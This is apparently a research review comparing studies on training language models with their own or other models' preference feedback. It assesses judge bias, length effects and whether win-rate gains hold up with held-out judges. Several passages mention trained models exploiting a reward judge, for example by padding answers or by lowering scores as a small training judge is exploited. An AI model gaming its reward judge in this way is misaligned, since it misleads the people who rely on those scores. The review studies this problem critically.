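The paper describes Gemma's feedback as better than "GPT4-level feedback". Self-feedback does beat GPT-4o's feedback on both measures, by 21.2 points on raw win rate and 6.9 after length correction. Against GPT-4o-mini, it leads by 5.5 points on raw win rate but trails by 1.2 after length correction. The standard errors on the paper's leaderboard suggest an error of about 2.4 points for a difference between two models, so the 5.5-point lead is probably real and the 1.2-point deficit is within that error.

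More surprisingly, training on random choices lowered the raw win rate from about 39% to 8.8%, whereas feedback that taught the model nothing should have left it almost unchanged. SimPO doesn't use a frozen copy of the starting model to limit how far training can move the model. *SPO*, a paper that proposes a different loss function, reports that methods without such a reference tend to over-optimise, which makes the model worse. That may have happened here. In this set-up, a feedback source that makes many arbitrary choices can therefore damage the model it trains.

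The researchers also removed each of the four criteria from Gemma's instructions, one at a time. Raw win rates fell by between 0.1 and 1.4 points. The researchers interpret this as evidence that all four criteria contribute, but differences this small could be noise. Removing the request for completeness lowered the win rate by only 0.9 points, so Gemma's apparent preference for longer answers probably doesn't come from that instruction.

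A further test scored the chosen answers directly on five qualities, such as correctness and clarity. Gemma's choices averaged 9.58 out of 10, GPT-4o-mini's 9.55 and GPT-4o's 9.52. Small differences are likely if the three sources often chose the same answer. But the paper doesn't say who or what gave the scores, so they are weak evidence that Gemma chose better.

### The three additional judges

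GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen2-72B had judged the AlpacaEval results up to this point. Yin and colleagues added three more judges to check that the improvements were robust and to "address potential evaluation bias":

| Judge | Gemma-2-9B-it | LC (%) | WR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Untrained | 64.19 | 45.22 |
| | Self-feedback | 68.26 | 73.11 |
| | Llama feedback | 59.96 | 36.77 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Untrained | 58.46 | 42.66 |
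| | Self-feedback | 64.54 | 69.50 |
| | Llama feedback | 58.65 | 38.39 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Untrained | 61.33 | 42.61 |
| | Self-feedback | 71.89 | 76.09 |
| | Llama feedback | 55.82 | 32.67 |

The paper doesn't calculate the differences between these scores, but they are easier to compare than the scores themselves:

| Difference in points | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen-2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
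| Self-feedback minus Llama feedback, WR | 36.3 | 31.1 | 43.4 |
| Self-feedback minus Llama feedback, LC | 8.3 | 5.9 | 16.1 |
| Self-feedback minus untrained, WR | 27.9 | 26.8 | 33.5 |
| Self-feedback minus untrained, LC | 4.1 | 6.1 | 10.6 |
| Llama feedback minus untrained, WR | −8.5 | −4.3 | −9.9 |
| Llama feedback minus untrained, LC | −4.2 | 0.2 | −5.5 |

Self-feedback beats Llama feedback with every judge on both measures. The paper gives no standard errors for these three judges. If those errors are similar to Qwen2-72B's, the smallest lead, 5.9 points, is about two and a half times its standard error. The 4.1-point gain over the untrained model with Llama-3.3-70B is less certain, at 1.7 times its standard error.

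These errors cover only the choice of prompts. Yin and colleagues report one trained model for each kind of feedback, so readers can't tell how much the scores would vary between training runs.

The three judges also seem to have scored the model from the smaller experiment, trained on 10,000 pairs, instead of the main model, trained on 60,000. The paper doesn't state how much training data this comparison used, but the win rates point to the smaller experiment. The main model's length-controlled win rate is higher than its raw win rate with both GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen2-72B. The smaller experiment's model has a lower length-controlled than raw win rate with Qwen2-72B, and the self-trained model in the three-judge table matches that pattern. If the judges did score the smaller experiment's model, their results confirm that the method works, but they didn't check the model behind the paper's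 headline scores.

### Why the Llama judges report a smaller gap

Both Llama judges are larger relatives of Llama-3-8B, the source of the cross-model feedback. Family bias would make them favour the model trained on that feedback, so self-feedback's lead would be smaller with them than with Qwen, as it was. The Llama judges are therefore the harder test for self-feedback, which still led despite a bias that probably worked against it.

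It is less clear how much of the narrowing comes from family bias. A judge that favours Llama's preferences should raise the Llama-trained model's score relative to the untrained model's. On length-controlled scores, self-feedback's lead is 10.2 points smaller with Llama-3.1-70B as the judge than with Qwen. Of those points, 5.7 come from a better result for Llama feedback relative to the untrained model, and the other 4.5 come from a smaller gain for self-feedback. With Llama-3.3-70B, the lead is 7.8 points smaller, but only 1.3 of those points come from a better result for Llama feedback. Family bias could therefore reasonably explain part of the narrowing with Llama-3.1 but little of it with Llama-3.3.

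The judges also differ in skill. Chen and colleagues, four of whom also worked on SAO, reported how often each judge picked the correct one of two answers:

| Judge | Mathematics (%) | Factual questions (%) | Programming (%) | Self-feedback's LC lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.4 | 78.1 | 76.7 | 16.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.2 | 79.8 | 73.7 | 8.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78.2 | 70.1 | 65.0 | 5.9 |

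On average, more accurate judges give self-feedback a larger lead. A judge that misses more real differences tends to find smaller gaps between models, whatever its family. In Chen and colleagues' test, one of the two answers was always the judge's own, so the accuracy figures are only a rough guide to judging skill on AlpacaEval. With only three judges, skill and model family predict the same pattern, so we can't tell from these data which explains it.

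Qwen-2.5-72B isn't an ideal neutral judge either. Yin and colleagues used its predecessor, Qwen2-72B, to compare training algorithms, prompt sources and feedback sources. In those tests, for example, SimPO reached a raw win rate of 74.0%, against 49.8% for DPO on the same data. If they chose SAO's settings by these scores, they may have fitted the method partly to Qwen2-72B's preferences, and Qwen-2.5-72B probably shares some of them. With an unrelated judge, the lead could be smaller than with Qwen-2.5-72B and larger than with the Llama judges.

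### How much of the gain goes with length

Self-feedback raises the raw win rate by 27 to 33 points over the untrained model, but the length-corrected win rate by only 4 to 11 points. Most of the raw gain is therefore associated with longer answers. The correction lowers the self-trained model's scores by 4 to 5 points and raises the untrained model's.

*SimPO* (2024), the paper that introduced the training algorithm, treats a length-controlled score above the raw score as a sign that a model hardly exploits length. By that test, the self-trained model exploits length with all three judges, and the Llama-trained model doesn't.

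One contrary result comes from *Reliability without Validity*, where Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts on MT-Bench had almost no correlation (0.0011) with the difference in length. But the study reports the same figure for the much smaller Qwen 3 8B, so the result may reflect the test more than either judge. On AlpacaEval, the correction changed Llama 3.3 70B's scores about as much as the other judges' scores, which suggests that length, or something correlated with it, affected its verdicts there.

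Length control doesn't remove every effect of length either. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a Llama-3-8B model trained to write answers of a requested length. Changing only the requested length moved its length-controlled win rate from 23% to 29%. That six-point difference is about as large as the self-trained Gemma's length-controlled gain with either Llama judge.

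The raw gain can't be dismissed as padding, however, because the untrained Gemma's answers may have been too short, and some of the added text may be useful. The main SAO model also keeps considerably more of its raw gain after length correction, well over half with both GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen2-72B.

A second round of self-training, however, brought the length problem back. After the self-trained model produced new data and trained on it, its raw win rate with Qwen2-72B rose another 12.4 points, to 86.5%, while its length-controlled score rose about 4 points.

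### Is the improvement genuine?

Yin and colleagues conclude that the three-judge results demonstrate "genuine alignment improvements rather than judge-specific overfitting". The results are better evidence against overfitting to a particular judge than for genuine improvements in alignment.

Gemma chose the training answers, so the obvious worry is that the trained model fits only Gemma's preferences. None of the five judges that scored the self-trained models on AlpacaEval comes from Google, and all five preferred them to the untrained one. A gain of this size across OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba models can't be a peculiarity of one judge. The evidence is still thinner than five judges would suggest, because two are Llamas and two are Qwens. (A later section deals with how to count related judges.)

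To show a genuine improvement, the researchers would also have to rule out a preference that all these judges share but careful readers don't. The paper includes an example of what this might look like, in which the prompt asks for famous actors who started their careers on Broadway. The untrained Gemma names 10 people, with a comment on each. The self-trained version names 33, sorted into groups, and describes them as actors who "gained initial recognition on Broadway". Its list includes Tom Hanks and Emma Stone, who were film stars long before they first appeared there, in 2013 and 2014. The untrained model makes mistakes too, such as crediting Meryl Streep with a Tony Award she never won. But a judge that rewards coverage and doesn't check names could easily prefer the longer list. The paper doesn't give any judge's verdict on this pair, and one example can't show how common the problem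 is.

Human ratings would help settle the matter, but the study has none, and the judges' verdicts are an imperfect substitute. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that Llama-3.1-70B, using AlpacaEval's instructions, matched human preferences in about 65% of comparisons. ArmoRM's rate was only slightly lower, at about 61%, yet Gemma barely improved on its raw win rate when ArmoRM supplied the feedback. A high win rate with a judge like Qwen2-72B may therefore depend on something other than how well the feedback matches people's preferences.

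The study also includes six standard benchmarks with known answers, which need no judge. The main SAO model averaged 74.41 on them, against 74.28 for Gemma before self-training. It gained 2.6 points on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and lost 2.1 points on school mathematics. Self-training therefore didn't cause the collapse in accuracy seen in some models that learn to exploit a judge. But these tests show no general gain in knowledge or reasoning, and they don't measure whether a long chat answer is helpful.

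### Better feedback, or feedback from the model itself?

Even if the improvement is real, the experiment doesn't show that a model learns better from its own feedback than from another model's, because Llama-3-8B may have been a poor source of feedback.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives good reason to suspect this. In its test, models compared pairs of answers in both orders. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of 1,120 pairs, against 44.4% for the smaller Qwen3-4B. Unlike SAO's instructions, this test allowed ties, so some of the inconsistencies were a tie in one order and a win in the other.

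Choosing between two answers from the same model is also especially hard. Llama-3.1-8B was inconsistent on 22.1% of pairs in Feng and colleagues' main test, where six different models wrote the answers, but on 57.3% when one model wrote all six. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found the same pattern in newer Gemma models. In one of its tests, Gemma-3-12B kept its verdict after the answers were swapped on 96% of the pairs that differed most in quality, but on only 57% of the closest pairs.

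If a feedback source decides by position on 60% of pairs and picks the better answer on the rest, about 30% of its choices will be wrong. The damage from random feedback suggests that training on such choices could make Gemma worse, even if it didn't matter which model made them.

But Llama's feedback had some value, since Llama-3-8B improved clearly when it went through the whole SAO process with its own choices. In Chen and colleagues' tests, its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, was also about as accurate as Gemma-2-9B, averaging 58.5% over the three subjects compared with Gemma's 60.5%. So poor judgment may not be the whole explanation. A model may also learn more from its own choices than from another model's, perhaps because they reflect distinctions it can already make.

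Self-feedback doesn't always work either. With Qwen2-72B as the judge, Gemma-2-2B gained 8.1 length-controlled points from SAO, while Llama-3.2-3B lost 1.8. Yin and colleagues suspect that weaker models can't judge their own answers well enough.

The SAO experiment compared self-feedback with Llama feedback on only one model, the 9B Gemma. It can't separate the skill of the feedback source from the benefit of a model learning from itself, because switching from Gemma's feedback to Llama's changes both.

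### A crossed design

Training a second model would separate them. Suppose researchers train both Gemma and Llama, each with Gemma's choices and with Llama's, using the same prompts and answers throughout. Let q be the number of points that a source's choices add to any model, and s the extra benefit when a model learns from its own choices. The advantage of own feedback over the other model's is then

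$$D_{\text{Gemma}} = q_{\text{Gemma}} + s - q_{\text{Llama}}, \qquad D_{\text{Llama}} = q_{\text{Llama}} + s - q_{\text{Gemma}}$$

Adding the two and halving the result gives s. Subtracting the second from the first and halving gives the difference in skill. In this invented example, Gemma's choices add 10 points, Llama's add 4, and learning from itself adds 3:

| Trained model | Gain from Gemma's choices | Gain from Llama's choices | Own minus other |
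|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Llama | 10 | 7 | −3 |

In the first row alone, self-feedback looks nine points better. Both rows together show that only three of those points come from a model learning from its own feedback, and the other six come from Gemma's better judgment. SAO's comparison has only the first row, so it can't separate the two effects.

The calculation assumes that a source's skill helps both models equally, which may not be true. A fuller design would use four or five feedback sources of similar skill from different developers. Researchers could match the sources beforehand by testing them on pairs of answers that people have already rated. Both answers in a pair would come from the same model, and each source would see every pair in both orders. Researchers would also need to repeat each training run a few times and report answer lengths.

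To separate family bias from differences in skill, researchers could compare the two versions of Gemma using three about equally accurate judges, one from Google, one from Meta and one from neither. Family bias should widen self-feedback's lead with the Google judge and narrow it with the Meta judge. A judge whose only fault is missing small differences would narrow the lead whatever its family. Any general preference for Gemma's style would mostly cancel out, because both versions started as the same model.

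People should also compare a sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote them, with several reviewers for each pair. When Feng and colleagues showed the same pairs to different graduate students in opposite orders, the students' verdicts were inconsistent on 33% of the hard pairs.

A minimal version would require training only two versions of Llama-3-8B, since two versions of Gemma already exist. Researchers would train both on the same 10,000 pairs, one with Gemma's choices and one with Llama's own.

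## Other experiments that vary the feedback source or the judge

SAO's evidence for self-feedback is a single comparison between a 9B model's own feedback and feedback from one outside source, which may have been weak. Other researchers have also trained models on their own feedback and on other models' feedback, and some results favor self-feedback while others favor outside feedback. Several teams also re-scored the finished models with judges that were not used in training, which tests whether a gain depends on one judge's preferences.

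### Self-rewarding models and the length of their answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B answer prompts and then grade its own answers. They turned the grades into preferences and trained the model on them with DPO. They count three iterations, but the first was supervised training on seed data, so this cycle ran twice. The final model placed above Claude 2, Gemini Pro and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, whose default judge, GPT-4 Turbo, had supplied none of the feedback. But the ranking used raw win rates, because the length-controlled win rate didn't exist yet.

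A later test suggests how much this matters. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, repeated the method on Mistral-7B-Instruct, again with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge:

| Round of self-training | LC (%) | WR (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 23.5 | 16.1 | 1,549 |
| 1 | 26.7 | 26.1 | 1,916 |
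| 2 | 24.8 | 27.2 | 2,446 |
| 3 | 24.0 | 28.4 | 2,871 |

The raw win rate rose by 12.3 points while the answers grew 85% longer. The length-controlled score peaked after one round and ended half a point above its starting value. Longer answers may also account for some of the original Llama gain.

Zhou and colleagues then compared four feedback sources on a weaker starting model, a Mistral-7B that they had given only basic instruction training. The first was the model's own verdicts. The second was its "implicit reward", which scores an answer by how much DPO training has raised that answer's probability relative to a reference model. The third was Skywork-Reward-8B, a separate model built for scoring answers. The fourth was the team's own method, which trains the model's verdicts and implicit reward to agree and learns only from pairs on which they do.

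| Feedback source | LC, GPT-4 Turbo (%) | MT-Bench grade, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Own verdicts | 10.7 → 10.7 | 5.68 → 5.55 |
| Own implicit reward | 10.7 → 14.2 | 5.58 → 5.91 |
| Skywork-Reward-8B | 10.2 → 15.9 | 5.41 → 5.80 |
| Both internal scores, made to agree | 10.8 → 24.9 | 5.39 → 6.18 |

An outside scorer beat the model's plain verdicts by about five points, and a more careful form of self-feedback beat the outside scorer by nine. Both judges ranked the more careful self-feedback first and plain verdicts last. They disagree about the middle two methods, but the final gap of 0.11 means little because the starting grades on MT-Bench already differ by up to 0.29.

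The plain verdicts failed because this Mistral model judged at about chance level, picking the right answer about half the time on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences. Its verdicts and its implicit reward also disagreed on about half of the training pairs. The winning method's advantage isn't all due to consistency, because the method also averages over two sets of judging instructions, shows each pair in both orders and penalises length, which the other methods in the table don't do.

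### Self-judging with more care

*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) started with a better judge, Qwen3-8B, and made fuller use of its verdicts. For each prompt, the model writes four answers and compares every pair four times, twice in each order, giving 24 verdicts. An answer's reward is roughly the share of its comparisons that it wins. Pairs of answers whose lengths differ by more than about 20% don't count, and a shorter winner earns more than a longer one. The model also gets a reward for each verdict that fits the overall ranking, so it trains as a judge at the same time.

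On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-controlled score rose from 52.4% to 59.9% and the raw win rate from 55.1% to 69.9%. The main text doesn't name the judge for these figures, but it was presumably the default, GPT-4 Turbo. Average length fell slightly, from 3,100 to 3,017, so padding is unlikely to explain the gains.

GPT-4o judged two further tasks, giving the trained model a win rate against the untrained one of 62.8% on news summaries and 61.5% on stories. When Ou and colleagues repeated the summary comparison on the same 300 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo, the trained model had 162 wins, 77 ties and 61 losses, a win rate of 66.8%. Its narrow lead over the much larger Qwen3-32B was less stable, at 52.7% with GPT-4o and about 50% with GPT-4 Turbo. Neither judge was used in training, but both are from OpenAI, and only GPT-4o judged the stories.

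Ou and colleagues also ran the 2024 self-rewarding method on Qwen3-8B. The resulting model scored 51.3% after length correction, a point below the untrained model. They left out the supervised training that the original method starts with, so this isn't a faithful replication.

A model that judges itself can use a frozen copy of its starting version or its current version, which changes as it learns. Stranges and Yang (2026), in *What Is Missing*, tried both on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their judge writes a sentence or two on what an answer lacks, and software scores the answer by how similar in meaning it is to that critique. High similarity is supposed to mean that little is missing. GPT-4o mini then compared each trained model with the untrained one on 1,000 prompts:

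| Feedback | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Critiques from a fixed copy | 52.0 |
| Critiques from the current model | 51.3 |
| Ordinary ratings from 1 to 10 | 50.1 |
| Random | 49.9 |

With 1,000 prompts, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so none of these figures differs clearly from 50% or from the others. A fixed judge may well be steadier, since its standard doesn't shift during training, but this experiment can't show that.

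One of the paper's examples suggests why the critiques helped so little. When prompted to name a sea snake that can stay in fire, the model answered that the yellow-bellied sea snake survives brief exposure because of its skin secretions. The self-judge's critique treated this as true and requested more detail about the secretions. Because the critique and the answer used the same words, the answer got 8.8 out of 10 and beat another answer that only named a snake.

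Random choices cut Gemma's raw win rate to 8.8% in the SAO experiment but did no visible harm in Stranges and Yang's experiment, which used a form of DPO and updated only a small set of added weights. This difference fits the suspicion that SimPO's lack of a reference model made bad feedback more damaging in SAO. It is weak evidence, though, because no feedback source changed this Llama model very much.

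### Cross-model entropy: a reward from another family

The clearest result against self-feedback comes from Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*. Their method, CME-GRPO, rewards a model for writing text that a second model, the verifier, finds predictable. It works as follows:

1. The model in training writes eight answers to a prompt.
2. The verifier, whose weights stay fixed, reads the prompt and each answer. It gives every token a probability based on the text before it. It writes nothing and states no preference.
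3. The reward for a token is the logarithm of that probability. A token with a probability of 0.5 earns −0.69, and one with 0.05 earns −3.00.
4. The software compares the eight rewards at each position, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.
5. Training makes tokens with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

For token t of answer i, with verifier π_φ, the reward and the adjusted reward are

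$$r_{i,t} = \log \pi_\phi(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t}), \qquad \hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{r_{i,t} - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

Models from different families divide text into tokens differently, so the software matches their tokens by characters. Suppose the trained model splits "unhappiness" into "un" and "happiness", while the verifier splits it into "unhappi" and "ness". Two of the seven letters in "unhappi" belong to "un", so "un" receives two sevenths of that token's log-probability. "Happiness" receives the other five sevenths and all of the log-probability of "ness". If the verifier's log-probabilities are −1.4 for "unhappi" and −0.1 for "ness", the rewards are −0.4 for "un" and −1.1 for "happiness".

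Gorbett and Shirazi trained the small base model Qwen2.5-0.5B with eight different verifiers. They compared the results on AlpacaEval prompts with the untrained base model and with Qwen's own instruct version, which had already had chat training:

| Verifier | Win rate against base (%) | Win rate against instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly initialised model | 55.8 | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B itself | 63.0 | 25.2 |
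| Gemma with about 4B parameters | 70.0 | 34.0 |

The Gemma verifier led by 7.0 and 8.8 points, which are about three and four times the standard errors with 805 prompts. The random-verifier control shows that nearly six points of each gain over the base model did not come from the verifier's knowledge. Self-verification gained almost nothing against the instruct model, which the untrained base model already beat about 23% of the time.

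The paper doesn't clearly say which judge produced these figures. Its main table averages verdicts from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, its appendix describes only GPT-5.2, and its comparison of verifiers doesn't name a judge. For what seems to be the same Qwen and Gemma pairing, the two-judge averages are 71.4% and 34.0%, so the choice of judge probably makes little difference here. The paper says the two judges agreed closely but doesn't give their scores separately. As far as is known, neither judge is related to Qwen or Gemma.

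### Why this result differs from SAO's

SAO and CME-GRPO use the word "self" for two different signals. In SAO, Gemma reads two answers and picks one by stated criteria, so it can choose an answer that it would have been unlikely to write. In CME-GRPO, the self-verifier only reports how likely the answer was. For the simplest version of the reward, the average over the model's answers is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = -H(\pi_\theta) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \parallel \pi_\phi)$$

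where H is the entropy, or variety, of the trained model's output, and D_KL measures how far that output is from the verifier's. With another model as the verifier, training pulls the model towards that other model. With a copy of itself, D_KL starts at zero, and the model can raise its reward only by concentrating on answers that it already considered likely. It has nothing new to learn from.

The confusion of terms goes beyond these two studies. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical paper, also defines self-reward as the log-probability a model assigns to its own answer, so its results don't necessarily apply to a model that gives verdicts.

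The feedback sources also differ in skill. The Gemma verifier was about eight times the size of the model it trained, while SAO's outside source, Llama-3-8B, was slightly smaller than the Gemma it trained. Gorbett and Shirazi's results with other verifiers suggest that coming from another family isn't enough. A 270M Gemma verifier did worse against the base model than Qwen's self-verification, at about 59%. Size alone isn't enough either, because a 1.5B Qwen verifier added nothing over the 0.5B one. The best results came from a verifier that belonged to another family and was considerably stronger.

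The size of the trained model probably matters too. In Roytburg and colleagues' tests, a 0.5B Qwen judge performed at roughly chance level, so self-feedback like SAO's would have given this model nearly random choices. However, even a model this small can supply predictability as a signal.

The signal is risky, however, because a fluent false statement can be very predictable. After CME training, a small Qwen model correctly named Canberra as Australia's capital, but falsely added that it was the country's largest city and was on the northern coast. Before the training, the model had stopped after the correct answer.

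Two other experiments suggest that the choice of feedback source matters less once every source is competent. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) used preferences from four kinds of source to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to write critiques. The model's own preferences worked about as well as those of stronger judges such as GPT-4o. Feedback from the same model did very badly in SAO, but this result suggests it can judge some tasks adequately, at least when training itself.

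*QUBRIC* (2026) varied the judge that supplied the training rewards while keeping the prompts and scoring criteria the same. Training with three different judges produced models of similar quality. One judge, a Claude Sonnet model, rewarded longer answers, and the model trained with it hit the length limit more often. The evaluation judge was also a Sonnet model, version 4.6. It replaced Claude Sonnet 4, which was no longer available, and the researchers used it to re-score every model in each comparison, including the starting model.

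### Re-scoring with judges that took no part in training

*Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) kept the training judge and changed the evaluation judge, the reverse of *QUBRIC*. Its method, Self-Evaluation Elicitation (SEE), teaches a model to answer a prompt and then predict the scores that a judge will give the answer. GPT-5.4 supplied all the training scores, rating each answer from 0 to 9 on five attributes.

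SEE alternates between two phases. In the first, the model earns a reward for good answers and accurate predictions:

$$r = 0.7\,q + 0.3\left(1 - \frac{\text{MAE}}{9}\right)^2$$

Here q is the judge's average score for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, divided by 9, and MAE is the average error of the model's five predictions. If the judge gives 8 for each of the three qualities and the predictions are off by one point on average, the reward is 0.7 × 0.89 + 0.3 × 0.79 = 0.86. In the second phase, the model learns to predict the judge's actual scores, and only the score tokens affect its weights.

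Before this training, self-evaluation could be very inaccurate. Qwen3-4B wrongly described the AK-47 as a bullpup rifle and rated its answer 8 for correctness, while GPT-5.4 rated the same answer 1.

Zhang and colleagues compared SEE with the untrained model and with a version that used only the first phase. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, neither of which had supplied training scores, then re-scored the answers. Both judges ranked SEE first and the untrained model last for quality and for accuracy of prediction on all four benchmarks, with both the Qwen model and Llama-3-8B.

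The size of the gains is more informative than the order. These are SEE's gains in quality over the untrained Qwen model, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.4 (training judge) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 6.0 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| WildBench v2 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

On HelpSteer2, the dataset that also supplied the training prompts, the held-out judges measured roughly half as much improvement as GPT-5.4, the training judge. On the other three benchmarks, they measured more improvement than GPT-5.4 did, which would be unlikely if the model had only learned GPT-5.4's preferences.

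*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a system whose instructions changed but whose weights did not. The gain was 0.069 with judges from the model family that had supplied the reward and 0.129 with Claude Opus 4.8, though on only 12 tasks.

SEE's win rates are weaker evidence. For Llama, SEE beat the one-phase version in seven of eight combinations of judge and benchmark. The exception was Arena-Hard with Gemini as the judge, where SEE trailed by half a point. Three of the seven leads were under two points, so they could be due to chance, like the deficit. Zhang and colleagues also trained each model only once and collected no human ratings. Their results show that the improvement carries over to other judges, but not whether people would notice it.

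### A training judge, a held-out judge and people

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) included human participants in *ActReview*. They trained an 8B Qwen model to identify a weakness in a scientific paper and then suggest a revision. GPT-5.4 rewrote the training examples, drew up the scoring criteria, supplied most of the rewards and judged the results. If a training judge ever overrates the model it helped train, it should do so in this experiment.

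As a check, human annotators, GPT-5.4, and a Claude model that had no role in the training compared the same pairs of outputs for 200 cases. The table shows ActReview's overall win rate against RbtAct and DeepReviewer, which are specialised reviewing models, and against Gemini, which had instructions to use the same format as ActReview.

| Task and opponent | GPT-5.4 (%) | Claude (%) | People (%) |
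|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses, RbtAct | 59.1 | 59.7 | 62.0 |
| Weaknesses, DeepReviewer | 73.6 | 72.9 | 72.8 |
| Weaknesses, Gemini | 60.5 | 62.3 | 59.9 |
| Revisions, RbtAct | 59.4 | 58.2 | 59.8 |
| Revisions, DeepReviewer | 68.5 | 71.4 | 71.9 |
| Revisions, Gemini | 54.3 | 55.6 | 54.7 |

Averaged over six comparisons, ActReview's win rate was 62.6% according to GPT-5.4, 63.4% according to Claude and 63.5% according to people, so GPT-5.4, the training judge, favoured it slightly less than the other two did. All three preferred ActReview in every comparison, although a win rate of 55% isn't clearly above 50% with 200 cases.

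The judges also scored narrower qualities, and GPT-5.4 may have overrated ActReview on one of them. It gave ActReview 83.6% against DeepReviewer for how easily an author could act on the suggestions, while Claude gave 78.0% and people 77.3%. This was the largest gap between GPT-5.4 and people in the comparison, and it was on the quality that the training most directly aimed to improve. The same gap didn't appear against the other two opponents.

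Ma and colleagues caution that a second judge can't entirely remove the influence of GPT-5.4, which still shaped the training data. A separate human review of 175 outputs found a flaw that win rates don't reveal. ActReview presented one possible revision as strictly necessary in 17.1% of cases, compared with 5.7% for GPT-5.1.

Gains don't always carry over to other judges this well. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, models were trained with a 1.7B judge, and their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell, even when the small judge reasoned before scoring. SEE used a far stronger training judge and only about 150 steps of reinforcement learning, so its model had fewer weaknesses in the judge to exploit and less time to find them.

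The table lists the main experiments. "Held" means that the claimed gain survived the checks in the third column.

| Study | Feedback source | Judges | Relation of judges to training | Did the result hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Self | GPT-4 Turbo (default) | No part in the feedback | Raw gain only; no length correction yet |
| Zhou and colleagues | Self, or a separate scoring model | GPT-4 Turbo; GPT-4o on MT-Bench | No part in the feedback | Plain self-feedback: no. Self-consistent version: yes |
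| Ou and colleagues | Self | GPT-4o; GPT-4 Turbo for summaries and presumably AlpacaEval | No part in the feedback | Yes against the untrained model |
| Stranges and Yang | Self, fixed or current | GPT-4o mini | No part in the feedback | No clear gain to test |
| Gorbett and Shirazi | Self, or verifiers from the same and other families | GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the main tests; unnamed for the verifier comparison | Main judges unrelated to the verifiers | Stronger outside verifier won; no separate scores by judge |
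| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4; Claude Sonnet 4.6; Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | First is the training judge; others held out | Yes, except one of eight Llama win rates |
| Ma and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4; Claude; people | First is the training judge; others held out | Yes, with similar win rates from all three |

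## Choosing judges and combining their verdicts

Researchers who re-score a fine-tuned model should decide which judges to use, and what to do when those judges disagree, before they see any scores. Afterwards, it is easy to find a reason to drop a judge whose scores are inconvenient.

### Listing the related models

The work starts with a list of every model that touched the training data, the feedback or the baseline answers. The list has to cover both models in a comparison, since a judge related to only one of them can tilt the result. For the SAO experiment, which compared a Gemma trained on its own choices with one trained on Llama's, it would look like this:

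| Model | Role | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-it | Starting point of both versions, and source of one set of choices | Exclude Google's models |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Source of the other set of choices | Exclude Llama models |
| Qwen2-72B | Judge in the tests that compared SAO's settings | Exclude it and flag its relatives |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Author of the baseline answers | Flag OpenAI's models |

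A judge that favours one set of choices can change which of the two versions ranks higher, so it should be left out. GPT-4 Turbo's link to the baseline answers probably lowers both versions' scores by similar amounts, so an OpenAI judge could be kept, with a note about the link.

All five judges that Yin and colleagues used are on this list or belong to a listed family. The paper reveals no link to judges from Anthropic, Mistral or DeepSeek. An excluded judge can still serve as a separate check if its bias is expected to work against the paper's claim. The two Llama judges provided such a check for SAO, since they preferred the self-trained version despite that expected bias.

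### Testing the candidates

An unrelated judge may still be a poor one. Two simple tests are to give it pairs of answers in which one is known to be better, and to show it each pair in both orders to see whether its verdict changes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) applied both tests to eight judges, using LLMBar, a benchmark whose weaker answers are often superficially attractive. Swapping the order changed 32.0% of verdicts from the small Qwen3-1.7B and between 11.7% and 14.7% from MiniMax models. Accuracy and the share of changed verdicts had a correlation of −0.957, so either test would have ranked these judges in much the same order.

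The order test needs no human labels. Feng and colleagues ran it on 13 judges, and the less consistent ones tended to make more errors on LLMBar and RewardBench 2, with rank correlations of 0.80 and 0.89. Testing one judge took 19,500 verdicts and cost less than seven dollars. But consistency alone isn't enough, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would pass perfectly.

The test pairs should also resemble the comparison that the judge will have to make. Feng and colleagues' easy pairs came from different models, and their hard pairs from a single one:

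| Judge | Inconsistent verdicts, easy set (%) | Hard set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6 | 38.8 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3 | 43.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4 | 50.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9 | 46.4 |

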